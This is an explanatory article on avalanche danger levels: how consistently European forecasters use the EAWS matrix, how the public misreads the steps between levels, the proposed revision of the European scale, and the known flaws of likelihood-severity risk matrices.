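The loose snow can largely be set aside because its main level is only 2. Both kinds of slab have a main level of 3, which is the natural choice. But if the wind slabs might be large, Müller and colleagues accept that a forecaster might be justified in choosing the bracketed 4. In the survey, 34% favoured a level other than 3 for this cell. The two slab problems also overlap on the eastern and southern slopes, and the instructions allow a higher level when overlapping problems create more places to trigger an avalanche.

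So a forecaster who follows every step can still end up at either 3 or 4. But the procedure leaves a record of the reason. A colleague who disagrees can see that the decision depended on the expected size of the wind slabs, and can dispute that estimate.

### Do forecasters agree on the factors?

A shared table produces consistent levels only if forecasters enter the same ratings. In *Unreliability in expert estimates of factors determining avalanche danger* (2024), Techel, Lucas and colleagues tested whether they do, using Swiss forecasts from the winter of 2023–24. These forecasts suited the test because Swiss forecasters rate the three factors independently before discussing them as a group.

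Forecasters chose exactly the same class for a factor only 60 to 65% of the time, Techel reports in *Response to review by Benjamin Reuter*. Most differences were small, with ratings less than one full class apart in more than 90% of cases. In 20 to 25% of cases, the forecasters were undecided between two neighbouring classes. These forecasters shared an employer, a set of data and a country, so agreement between services is unlikely to be better.

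If two forecasters differ by one class on a single factor, the table gives them different danger levels about two times in five. This estimate comes from a hypothetical example in the 2024 study, in which two forecasters differ this way in half of all cases and otherwise agree completely. On average, they would get different levels in about 21% of all cases.

### Three winters of daily use

The survey lacked the time pressure and consequences of a real forecast. To see how forecasters used the matrix at work, Techel, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected factor ratings and published levels from 26 European services over the first three winters after its introduction (*The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, Part B). They had more than 32,000 cases for dry snow alone, about a third of them from Norway. For each case, they compared the published level with the main level in the matching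 cell of the matrix.

For dry snow, the median rate at which services deviated from the matrix was 4%, but the rate was 36 to 39% in Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland, and 10 to 21% in Piedmont, Livigno and Sweden. Switzerland is a special case because its forecasters chose the level in group discussion, without using the matrix. The researchers had to translate the North American terms used by the Scottish and Swedish services into the European classes, which may have increased the apparent deviation.

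In most cells, forecasters nearly always chose one level, even where the table offered two. There were two important exceptions, and both involve the frequency class "some":

- Poor stability, some points and size 2 has level 2 as its main level and 3 in brackets. Services that often departed from the table used this cell for 27% of their level 2 forecasts and 26% of their level 3 forecasts.
- Very poor stability, some points and size 3 has level 3 as its main level and 4 in brackets. The same services used it for 10% of their level 3 forecasts and 25% of their level 4 forecasts.

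Services that followed the table closely used the first of these cells for only 7% of their level 3 forecasts. When they published level 3, they had usually rated one factor a class higher, for example "many" points instead of "some". They may have rated the snow more carefully, or they may have decided on level 3 first and then adjusted a factor until the table produced it. Techel and colleagues raise the second possibility but call it speculative, since they didn't know the forecasters' reasons. If forecasters often adjust factors this way, a deviation rate of 4% is weak evidence that the table influences the level.

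The matrix worked less well for wet and gliding snow. Wet-snow avalanches and gliding avalanches, in which the snow slides along the ground, mostly release naturally, which by definition means very poor stability. Bavarian forecasters accordingly rated stability as very poor in 92% of such cases, but forecasters in Piedmont did so in only 1%, and a few services never did. The services that seldom used "very poor" never published level 4 for these problems. EAWS now describes the matrix as most suitable for dry snow, because forecasters tended to choose a lower level for wet or gliding snow given the same combination of factors.

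There was almost no evidence about the top of the scale because the 26 services issued level 5 only once in three winters. That forecast was for size 4 avalanches, so it did not use the size 5 cell on which 99% of the survey vote had agreed.

In its 2025 revision, EAWS used these results to remove the bracketed level from four cells in which forecasters almost always chose the main one, and to remove the colour from six cells that they rarely or never used. About half of the cells still contain two levels, and deleting the bracketed ones would have hidden the forecasters' uncertainty. Benjamin Reuter, who reviewed the study before publication, asked whether optional levels encourage forecasters to depart from the table, when the goal was consistency. Techel replied that he and his co-authors had hoped to resolve the ambiguous cells, but that for many of them the study produced no evidence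 for a change.

### The trouble with "some"

Much of the disagreement about the level has therefore become disagreement about the factors. Müller and colleagues consider unreliable factor ratings the main obstacle to more consistent levels, and frequency is the hardest factor to define precisely. A forecaster can picture an avalanche large enough to bury a car, or a slope that one skier could set off, but has no comparable picture for the frequency class "some". That class is defined mostly by what it is not, though the definition adds that these weak spots tend to lie in similar terrain, such as gullies or near ridgelines. Weak spots are also uncommon in absolute terms, so all the frequency classes fall within a narrow range of low percentages.

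The class "some" is also broad. In Part B, forecasters chose it in 82% of their level 3 forecasts, and it was common at level 2 as well. According to the 2025 definitions, people can trigger avalanches in "a few [or some]" locations at level 2 and in "some [or many]" at level 3. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends partly on undefined words for quantity, as it has since 1993.

Dividing the level into factors still helps forecasters see where they disagree. Under the old scale, two forecasters who chose levels 2 and 3 might know only that they disagreed. With the matrix, they may find that they agree about stability and size and differ only about frequency, a smaller question that evidence could in principle settle.

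### The North American route

North American forecasters also break the danger into parts, but they have no standard table for turning those parts into a danger level. They use the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard to identify what kind of avalanche problem exists, where it is, how likely an avalanche is, and how big it would be. They judge likelihood from how sensitive the snow is to a trigger and how widespread the problem is, then plot it against size on a chart. By design, the model does not assign a danger level, so forecasters choose one by judgement.

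Clark examined that step in *Exploring the link between the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard*, a 2019 master's thesis at Simon Fraser University. According to Techel and colleagues' summary of the Canadian results, the same combination of likelihood and size led to different danger levels depending on the type of avalanche problem and, at times, the agency. Forecasters can therefore agree on the parts and still reach different levels if they combine them differently. A table addresses that weakness directly, though European experience with wet snow suggests that a single table may not suit every type of avalanche.

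The two methods also treat location differently. Forecasters using the North American model describe how widely a problem extends, while those using the matrix estimate how many points within that area are weak. A wind slab might be present on every eastern slope but easy to trigger at only a few spots. Müller and colleagues warn that someone who converts extent directly into frequency will probably overstate the frequency and arrive at too high a danger level.

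### More data, more training or more forecasters

Better data is the most obvious remedy. Computer simulations of the snowpack can already estimate stability at many more places than observers can reach, and Müller and colleagues suggest combining them with machine learning. The Swiss and Norwegian test data show that frequency rises with the danger level, but researchers have calculated frequencies from different kinds of evidence, and EAWS considers the results too dissimilar to combine into common thresholds. Reuter argued that such data could at least sharpen the descriptions of the classes. Techel agreed, but pointed out that someone would still have to decide what counts as "some", even with abundant data.

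Training could help forecasters use the words more similarly. It seems most promising for steady differences, such as those between Bavaria and Piedmont over wet snow, because services can identify and discuss them. The evidence is indirect, however, because neither part of the study compares forecasters before and after training. Services that followed the table closely used fewer cells for each level, but Techel and colleagues did not know in detail how each service had introduced the matrix, and forecasters would produce the same pattern if they adjusted their factor ratings.

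The evidence for finer classes is stronger. The avalanche services in Switzerland, Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino let forecasters show where within a class their rating lies. Techel and colleagues used these ratings to examine the ambiguous cell for poor stability, some points and size 2. The Swiss service published level 3 in 57% of 964 such cases, and the other three in 25% of 282. Yet in both groups, level 3 became more common as ratings moved closer to "very poor" or "many". The forecasters apparently ordered the cases similarly but set the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in different places.

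Techel and colleagues suggested dividing this cell to give more precise guidance. Reuter objected that finer divisions would reduce the simplicity that makes a classification useful. Techel replied that choosing one class early loses information before the final step, like rounding in the middle of a calculation. The 2025 matrix doesn't divide the cell, but forecasters who are unsure can mark several cells and take the level that appears most often, or the higher level in a tie.

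The remaining proposal is to combine the ratings of several forecasters. If their errors are independent, averaging $n$ ratings divides the typical noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of three ratings would have about 58% as much noise as a single rating. This is only a rough guide on an ordinal scale, and forecasters would need to write down their ratings before they talk, as the Swiss do. Müller and colleagues rely on general research about pooled judgement and do not test the proposal directly on avalanche levels. Combining ratings would also require more staff, since a single forecaster is responsible for each area in most European services.

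Pooling can't remove a bias that everyone in the group shares. Three Scottish forecasters would probably still put more combinations at level 5 than three Swiss ones. A panel drawn from several services might reduce that difference, but the services would first have to agree on whose idea of level 5 to adopt.

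## How the public reads avalanche levels, and the rewriting of the European scale

Skiers could misunderstand a danger level even if every forecaster chose the same one for the same snow. Most research on avalanche levels has looked at how forecasters produce them. In spring 2019, when North American services had been publishing levels for 25 years, Simon Fraser University in Canada ran a large online survey to test how the public understands and uses them.

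The researchers recruited people through social media and the websites of forecast centres, and analysed answers from 3,195 residents of the United States and Canada. About three-quarters were mainly backcountry skiers or snowboarders. Only 18% had no avalanche training, and 15% had taken courses meant for aspiring professionals. People who volunteer for a survey about avalanche forecasts are probably better informed than the average skier, so the results are likely to overstate how well the public understands the forecasts.

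When asked to type the levels in order from memory, 69% of participants got all five right. The figure was 93% for most people with professional training who spent more than 20 days a winter in the backcountry, and 32% for people with no training who spent ten days or fewer there. Participants forgot "Extreme" most often.

### Equal steps on a slider

Knowing the order of the danger levels doesn't tell a skier how much worse one level is than the next. To measure how people perceive these differences, the researchers used a scale from 0, for no avalanche hazard, to 100, for widespread, large natural avalanches that reach valley bottoms. For each danger level, participants set one slider to the mildest conditions they associated with it and another to the most severe. The ranges could overlap or leave gaps. After discarding answers from people who had misused the sliders or whose levels didn't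 rise steadily, the researchers used a statistical model to sort the remaining 2,684 into seven typical patterns.

About 61% of participants drew roughly equal steps between the levels, 32% drew steps that shrank towards the top, and only 7% drew steps that grew.

Training and experience didn't correct this. People with professional training were no more likely than others to draw growing steps, but they were more likely to draw equal steps with wide ranges, especially for "considerable". Among everyone else, those who spent more than 50 days a winter in the backcountry were more likely to draw shrinking steps. The researchers suspect that people learn too little from time in the mountains, because avalanches are rare and a skier who crosses a dangerous slope safely may never find out how close it came to sliding. The official North American graphic may not help either, since it shows every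 level as a block of the same size.

### How steeply the danger rises

Measurements suggest that the steps between levels do grow. Researchers have estimated them from the state of the snow and from accidents (e.g. Techel and colleagues, 2015; Winkler and colleagues, 2021), and together their results indicate that danger rises two- to fourfold with each level. Deaths per winter day, calculated from EAWS's figures, fit that range, rising by a factor of 2.4 to 3 per level.

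Factors of this size compound quickly. The table sets level 5 at 100 and works downwards:

| Level | Equal steps | Danger doubles each level | Danger quadruples each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If danger rises in equal steps, level 3 is three times as dangerous as level 1. If danger doubles with each level, level 3 is four times as dangerous, and if it quadruples, sixteen times. A skier who assumes equal steps may therefore badly underestimate how much more dangerous level 3 is than level 1. The same skier also underestimates the gap between levels 3 and 5, but that error matters less because hardly anyone tours at level 5.

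The slider may exaggerate the misunderstanding. It moved two points at a time, and to show danger quadrupling with each level, a participant had to fit the first three levels into its bottom 6 points. A participant could also know that each level is several times as dangerous as the last and still space the levels evenly, as people do with earthquake magnitudes. But the finding doesn't depend entirely on the slider, because earlier experiments, in which people chose between different kinds of terrain at different danger levels, also found roughly equal steps.

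The accident figures are hard to interpret because people become more careful as the level rises. Some studies that allow for how often each level applies, including the one from 2015, found similar accident rates at levels 3 and 4, but this doesn't mean the snow is equally dangerous at both. davidof (2026), in the blog post *Rethinking Avalanche Risk*, notes that at higher levels fewer people go touring, and those who do choose lower peaks and easier routes. The post puts the risk of a serious avalanche at 2.5 times the level 1 figure on level 2 days and six times on level 3 days. It doesn't name the study behind these numbers, but they imply a factor of about 2.5 per level, which agrees with better-documented research. If skiers' caution reduces accidents at the higher levels, the danger of skiing the same route every day would rise faster from level to level than these figures suggest.

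### Level 3 in practice

Participants in the Simon Fraser survey also said how each level affected their decision to go into the backcountry. Levels at the ends of the scale often determined that decision. About a third would go primarily because the level was "low", 62% stayed at home at both "high" and "extreme", and 91% stayed at home at "extreme". But at "considerable", about 90% of participants belonged to groups that mostly relied on other parts of the forecast, such as the description of the avalanche problems.

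How people drew the steps between levels had no obvious connection with how they said they used the levels. The researchers suggest that the travel advice printed beside each level may guide people more than their sense of the distances, which would make the misunderstanding less harmful than it looks. But the question covered only whether people go out, and the answers were self-reported. An error about the size of the steps could matter more once a skier is out on a level 3 day and has to choose a slope.

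More people die in avalanches at level 3 ("considerable") than at any other level, and it is close to the highest danger most skiers encounter. Between 2010 and 2019, Avalanche Canada used "considerable" for 29% of its ratings and a higher level for only about 6%. Because 3 is the middle number on the scale, people can easily mistake it for an average day.

The signal word "considerable" may also be less intuitive than the others. In the survey, 35 people who didn't normally read avalanche forecasts put the five words in order. Nine made mistakes, and seven of those involved "considerable". Five people swapped it with "high", which would at least make them more careful, and two with "moderate". With so few people, this is only a hint.

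Level 3 also covers very different situations. Fresh storm snow may slide easily but in small avalanches, while a weak layer deep in the snowpack may be hard to trigger but release a large one. Davidof says, again without naming a study, that level 3 days are twice as dangerous when the forecast mentions a persistent weak layer. The wide ranges that well-trained participants drew for "considerable" may reflect this variety. If so, they understood the level better than their equal steps suggest.

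### The words below the level

A skier who looks beyond the danger level for help finds more words to interpret. Thumlert and colleagues found that even avalanche professionals disagree about what terms such as "possible" and "likely" mean, so a beginner can't be expected to know what the forecaster meant.

Evidence from Switzerland is more encouraging. Forecasters there write their danger descriptions from a catalogue of set phrases with a limited vocabulary. Hutter, Techel and Purves (2021), in *How is avalanche danger described in textual descriptions in avalanche forecasts*, analysed almost 6,000 of these descriptions. They had forecasters sort the words and phrases into ranked classes for how easily avalanches release, how many places are dangerous and how large the avalanches may be. The forecasters were fairly consistent, with kappa values from 0.64 to 0.87. The descriptions also matched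 the danger levels sensibly, with larger avalanches described at higher levels.

The two findings are compatible because forecasters can agree that one phrase means more danger than another without agreeing on a probability for either. Unlike their readers, the Swiss forecasters also shared an employer and a phrase catalogue. The study shows that they understood one another's phrases, but it doesn't show that skiers understood them.

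Hutter and colleagues also found that forecasters gave less detail about intermediate conditions, where readers need it most, than about extreme ones. At level 2, forecasters often left out key information, such as how many places were dangerous. They apparently found it hard to describe a situation that was neither rare nor common, just as users of the European matrix struggled with the word "some".

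Experienced users disagree about where the published level applies. At its June 2025 assembly, EAWS (2025) recorded two views among warning services and practitioners. In Switzerland, the level applies to the "core zone", the altitudes and slope directions that the forecast marks as most dangerous, and skiers can generally assume one level lower elsewhere. In Germany, the level applies to the whole region, and the core zone only marks its most dangerous places. On a level 3 day, a skier who leaves the core zone would therefore expect level 2 in Switzerland and level 3 in Germany.

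### A new text for the European scale

European services have been working on a new version of the scale for six years. SLF explains that forecasters now assess danger more systematically than in 1993 and use new terms, and that their readers have changed too. *Bringing the European Avalanche Danger Scale to the 21st Century*, a 2024 conference paper, describes the resulting mismatch between the concepts of the matrix, which forecasters use, and the older vocabulary of the public scale. It proposes simple wording that still corresponds unambiguously to the technical definitions and works in many languages.

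Old versions of the text also stay in circulation. *Avalanche Danger Scale According EAWS*, a page by the Polish mountain rescue service GOPR, describes level 5 avalanches as large and in some cases very large. The current text describes them as very large and often extremely large. The difference probably dates from 2017, when EAWS renamed the avalanche sizes.

The June 2025 assembly accepted a draft for consultation but chose dark red instead of black as the colour for level 5. The consultation ran from September 2025 to April 2026. It included a public survey in English, German, French and Italian that took about ten minutes, and SLF particularly encouraged beginners to take part.

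The *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale* separates a technical description from the text for the public. The table compares its public wording for levels 3 and 5 with the present scale, in shortened form:

| | Present scale | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 3** | Considerable | Considerable |
| Conditions | Snow moderately to poorly bonded on many steep slopes | Critical |
| Triggering | Possible even with a low load | Easy in some places |
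| Natural avalanches | Some large ones in certain situations, very large ones in isolated cases | Possible in some places |
| Possible harm | Not described directly | Can kill people and sometimes damage a small building |
| **Level 5** | Very high | Extreme |
| Conditions | Snow poorly bonded and largely unstable in general | Extraordinary |
| Natural avalanches | Numerous very large and often extremely large ones, even on gentler slopes | Widely expected |
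| Possible harm | Not described directly | Catastrophic for infrastructure and potentially for entire villages |

The draft should be easier for a beginner to use, because most people can picture an avalanche that damages a small building, whereas hardly anyone outside the field knows what "moderately to poorly bonded" snow looks like. The word "critical" also makes it harder to mistake level 3 for an average day.

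The travel advice is also more direct. At level 4, the recommendations on the GOPR page call for extensive experience in assessing avalanche danger, while the draft advises against travel in avalanche terrain. At level 3, the draft recommends cautious route-finding and conservative decisions. If the Simon Fraser researchers are right that people respond mainly to the advice, the change in its wording may be the most useful one.

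The draft's public text is simpler partly because it hides overlaps between levels. In it, people can trigger avalanches in "a few places" at level 2, "some places" at level 3 and "many places" at level 4. The technical column keeps the overlapping terms of the 2025 definitions. The matrix allows a forecaster who finds weak spots in "some" places to choose level 2, and the public would then read "a few". At level 3, the draft also has "some places" where the old text had "many steep slopes". The old phrase refers to slopes with weak snow, while the new one refers to places where an avalanche is easy to trigger. But a skier who remembers the old wording could conclude that level 3 has become milder, although forecasters will apply it exactly as before.

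The draft does little to show how much danger increases from one level to the next, and doesn't mention that it may double or quadruple. SLF wants readers to see immediately that a higher level means greater danger, but most participants in the North American survey already knew the order. The descriptions of harm do suggest a steep rise, from a small building to entire villages, but they barely differ between levels 1 and 2, where avalanches can sometimes bury and kill a person.

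There is also some evidence that new descriptions have little effect if the signal word stays the same. Before the last North American revision, the polling company Ipsos Reid (2009) tested new definitions on backcountry users. With the new descriptions alone, people chose safer terrain at "considerable" than with the old definitions. When the familiar signal words were included, they went back to their original choices. This was one survey of people who already knew the words, and newcomers might respond differently. Still, the European draft also keeps "considerable", so a test of its wording should include the signal words and measure what people would do, as well as whether they find the text clear.

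### Why five levels remain

Several North American researchers have gone further and proposed removing a level. McClung (2000) argued that four levels would be easier for recreational users to understand, and Conger (2004) added that "considerable" would then move into the upper half of the scale. Eyland (2018) studied parking and permit data from Glacier National Park in British Columbia. He found that people treated "moderate" and "considerable" much alike when deciding whether to go out, but saw "high" as far more dangerous. He recommended dropping "extreme".

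Removing "extreme" from the scale would make little difference to skiers, since most already stay at home at "high". Forecasters also struggle to predict "extreme". Statham and colleagues (2018) compared forecasts in the Canadian Rockies with the forecasters' assessments the following day. The levels matched 84% of the time when the forecast was "low", 55% when it was "high" and 11% when it was "extreme", though the last figure comes from very few cases.

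Those arguments are weaker in Europe, where the scale also serves authorities responsible for roads and villages. The *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale* has a separate column of recommendations for them. Evacuations and access restrictions are "sometimes" necessary at level 4 and "often" at level 5, when avalanches may also reach places outside their known paths. Merging levels 4 and 5 would remove a distinction that a mayor may need once in a decade. It would also mean retraining millions of users and would make the scale less like the North American one, when EAWS had set out to bring the two closer. The new name for level 5, "extreme", is already used in North America.

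Other users want more levels. At the 2025 assembly, representatives of the Austrian Alpine Club and a Bavarian mountain safety commission asked for subdivisions like the Swiss ones in every country. Thomas Feistl of the Bavarian warning service replied that the subdivisions had no clear definition, so countries couldn't yet introduce them uniformly. He warned that Europe could lose some of the consistency it had gained if each country invented its own criteria. He wanted services to resolve their remaining differences over the five main levels first, which seems reasonable given how often forecasters still disagree by one level.

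The new scale was not final as of 7 October 2026. The working group had scheduled revisions for May and for July and August, so the final wording may differ from the draft. EAWS members are due to vote on the scale at an online assembly at the end of October. If they approve it, services will introduce it by the winter of 2027–28. Christoph Mitterer of the Tyrolean warning service gave the same date in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Neue Lawinenskala*.

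## Risk matrices: what is lost when likelihood and severity share one level

The European avalanche matrix has three inputs. Industry and government more often use a table with two inputs, called a risk matrix. A rater puts a hazard in one of several likelihood categories and one of several severity categories, then reads the risk level, usually shown as a colour, from the cell where the two meet. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists uses from terrorism analysis to highway construction, and the World Health Organization uses risk matrices for public health emergencies and drinking water.

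Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces a typical example from the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882C:

| | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Critical | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Marginal | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

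Some organisations use numbers instead of words. The University of Greenwich, for instance, scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Multiplying ordinal scores can mislead, just as averaging them can, even though it looks more exact than using words. Suppose each step on either scale means a fivefold increase. A hazard with scores of 3 and 3 then has the same expected harm as one with scores of 1 and 5, because two steps down on one scale cancel two steps up on the other. Yet their risk scores are 9 and 5.

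### When the smaller risk gets the higher level

Cox asked whether the levels rank hazards in order of expected harm. For a hazard with only one possible outcome, expected harm is probability times severity.

In a simple example of a two-by-two risk matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Hazards above 0.5 on both axes are rated high, those below 0.5 on both are low, and the rest are medium.

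| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.485 | Medium |
| B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.260 | High |

Hazard A has almost twice the expected harm of hazard B but gets the lower level. Its probability falls just below the upper category, and the matrix treats its near-maximum severity the same as a severity of 0.51. A manager who relied on the levels and could afford to fix only one hazard would fix B, even though A has the higher expected harm.

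Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the military matrix. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as frequent. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak's level is medium, while a 10-pound spill is at least marginal, so the second leak's level is high. But the medium-level leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the high-level one.

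Such reversals are one reason Cox concludes that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. On the two-by-two matrix, if all values are equally likely and the two axes are independent, 12.5% of pairs consist of a high hazard and a low one, and the high hazard always has more expected harm. In another 37.5%, both hazards have the same level, so the matrix doesn't rank them. The other 50% consist of a medium hazard and either a high or a low one, and readers can't tell from the levels alone whether the order is right.

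Even so, the levels reverse the true order in only about 5% of all pairs under the same assumptions. Cox's figure of less than 10% is therefore the share of pairs whose ranking a user can be certain of, not the share that the matrix ranks correctly.

### What Cox's rules do to the colours

Since no matrix can rank every pair correctly, Cox asked what a reasonable one should achieve at a minimum. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, sets out his three axioms:

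- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has more expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity can't move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with equal expected harm get the same colour, at least as far as red and green are concerned.

The third axiom needs an exception for the middle colours. On a graph of probability against severity, all points with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, which the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells cannot follow.

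For the same geometric reason, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. An equal-harm curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be worse than some red ones. A red cell also cannot be in the lowest probability or severity category, because those categories run down to zero and each of their cells contains hazards with almost no expected harm.

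Cox proves from the three axioms that every cell in the lowest row and column must be green, and that the next row and column can't contain red. So with three colours, a three-by-three matrix has only one possible design, with five green cells, three yellow ones and one red one in the corner where both inputs are highest. A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible design, with four red cells. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy all three axioms, because a hazard can move diagonally from the low cell to the high one without passing through a medium cell.

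Many matrices in use break these rules. The military matrix rates an improbable catastrophe as medium, where Cox's theorem requires green, and a remote catastrophe as high, where the theorem forbids red. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, found that most of the oil-industry papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

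But following the rules can also give strange results. On a three-by-three matrix with equal steps, the lowest probability category runs from zero to one in three, so the worst possible event would be rated green even with a 33% chance of happening. Few safety managers would accept that. Some might also want to treat one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each, but Cox's theorem doesn't cover that preference because it measures risk as probability times severity.

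### When a coin toss would do better

The errors are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe hazards are the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's theoretical example, in which the two always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75, the two-by-two matrix gives these results:

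| Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The hazard at the low level has more than twice the expected harm of the other two. Any low hazard on this line has more expected harm than any medium one, because low hazards have at least 0.125 and medium ones have less. Anyone who relies on the levels to compare a low hazard with a medium one will therefore get the order wrong every time, whereas guessing at random would be right half the time.

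Frequency and severity are probably often negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that safety work concentrates on the hazards with the worst consequences and makes them rarer. To see how much this matters in practice, they placed twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a matrix, mostly using Canadian data from blood donors, and found a correlation of −0.81.

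Yet every real infection at the medium level had a higher calculated risk than every one at the low level. The researchers found reversals only after adding four invented data points to fill a gap in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risks were far lower than that of a real virus at the low level. The calculations also relied on the researchers' own severity scores, which rose tenfold with each category. Negative correlation therefore makes reversals possible, but how often they happen depends on where the hazards lie, and Cox's straight line is close to the worst case.

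### Different hazards at the same level

Hazards at the same level can carry very different risks, a fault Cox calls range compression. In the transfusion study, the calculated risks at the low level ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. A hospital could not use the level to decide which low risk to tackle first.

A single level also doesn't show whether the danger comes from likelihood or severity. In the transfusion data, HIV had very high severity and extremely low frequency, while hepatitis G had very low severity and high frequency. Both had a calculated risk of 0.1, so it was reasonable to give them the same level, but a blood bank would want to know how severe each one was, because failing to detect HIV in screening would have very different consequences from failing to detect hepatitis G.

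The military matrix has the same problem at medium, which covers both improbable catastrophes and frequent trivial mishaps, so a reader who sees only the level can't tell which is meant. Frequent mishaps leave plenty of records, which an engineer can use to find out whether a repair has worked. Years without an accident prove little about an improbable catastrophe, and emergency plans may matter more than repairs.

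### Several raters, the same hazards

So far, every hazard has had a known probability and severity. In practice raters have to choose the categories, and they often choose differently.

Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, asked 44 safety analysts to rate six risks at an airbag factory, including noise, falling objects and being hit by a forklift. All the analysts received the same descriptions, pictures and videos. They used four methods, two ordinary matrices and two with extra factors, and each method gave one of five risk levels. Five months later, 39 of the analysts rated the risks again.

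The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle many raters. In most cases alpha was below 0.6, which they had defined as low agreement. This was true of both the inputs and the final levels, whether they compared different analysts or the same analyst's two ratings. Experience and expertise appeared to make no difference.

Six risks are a small sample. If most of them were similarly dangerous, alpha could be low even if the ratings varied only modestly, just as kappa falls when one level dominates. But the analysts also agreed poorly with their own earlier ratings of the same evidence, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

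*Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a paper on a large European airline, found little better agreement among accident specialists. Ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level for each of twelve real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. A second study at the same airline used software to weigh the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found only four of them reliable enough to serve as experts.

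The investigators had to judge two outcomes because most hazards can cause harm of more than one severity. A fall on the stairs may cause a bruise or a death. Expected harm includes both, each multiplied by its probability, but a rater can enter only one severity category in a matrix. One rater may choose the worst outcome and another the most likely one. Cox argues that no objective choice is possible when the consequences are uncertain, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

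The likelihood categories can be just as unclear. *Hazard Identification and Risk Prioritization Among Vendors and Visitors*, a study of an Indonesian market, used the wording of an Australian and New Zealand standard, in which an "unlikely" event "could occur at some time" and a "possible" one "might occur at some time". These definitions seem too similar for a rater to tell apart. Krisper finds a similar gap in the car safety standard ISO 26262, where some driving situations occur "a few times a year" and others "once a month or more often", so the boundary between them is unclear. Choosing the lower category in a borderline case can lower the required safety class by one, which Krisper says halves the development work, so a manufacturer would have an obvious reason to choose it.

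Better wording might not be enough to make ratings consistent. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors of public leisure activities gave the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after the assessors had spent a long time reflecting and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that people seldom state. If they are right, some raters disagree about which dangers matter as well as about what the categories mean.

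### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of the matrix tend to value the process more than the result. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused, draws managers' attention to the most important risks and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He accepts most of Cox's findings but objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices without considering the information people would actually put into them.

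The transfusion study partly supports him, since the reversals appeared only with invented data. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations shouldn't abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them. The argument about discussion is also plausible, since a risk matrix, like the avalanche one, lets raters see which input they disagree about. But it doesn't answer Cox's criticism, because an organisation could have the same discussion and then ignore the colours, and many organisations use the colours to allocate money.

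In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), Nijs Jan Duijm addresses the weaknesses that critics had identified with advice on scaling the categories and choosing the colours. He also proposes a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative in some cases. Such a diagram would show hazards A and B at their actual positions, and a curved boundary could follow equal expected harm, which the edges of cells can't do.

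Better scaling can remove some of the faults of a risk matrix. If every category on both axes covers a tenfold range, one step up in likelihood offsets one step down in severity, so all the cells along a diagonal can share a colour. Hazards in the same cell may still differ by a factor of up to 100 in expected harm, and hazards on neighbouring diagonals may still be in the wrong order, but hazards two diagonals apart will always be in the right order. A designer who leaves a yellow diagonal between green and red can therefore ensure that no green hazard has greater expected harm than a red one, without making every improbable catastrophe green.

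This works only if the lowest categories have a lower limit. The lowest likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, was "less than 0.2%", which covers both one in 600 and one in a billion. Raters also have to know roughly which tenfold range a hazard belongs in. Better matrix design can reduce the reversals and much of the range compression, but raters can still disagree about an event that has never happened.

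Krisper would replace matrices with simulation. In the method he prefers, experts estimate a range for each input, and a computer simulates many combinations to calculate the chance of exceeding each size of loss. This avoids the boundaries between cells and shows the uncertainty. But experts may disagree about the ranges as much as they do about the categories, and for a rare catastrophe, a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to base a decision on.

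### Publishing likelihood and severity separately

A less radical change would be to publish the likelihood and severity categories separately. The UK register does this by placing each threat on a grid, where readers can tell a rare, severe threat from a common, minor one.

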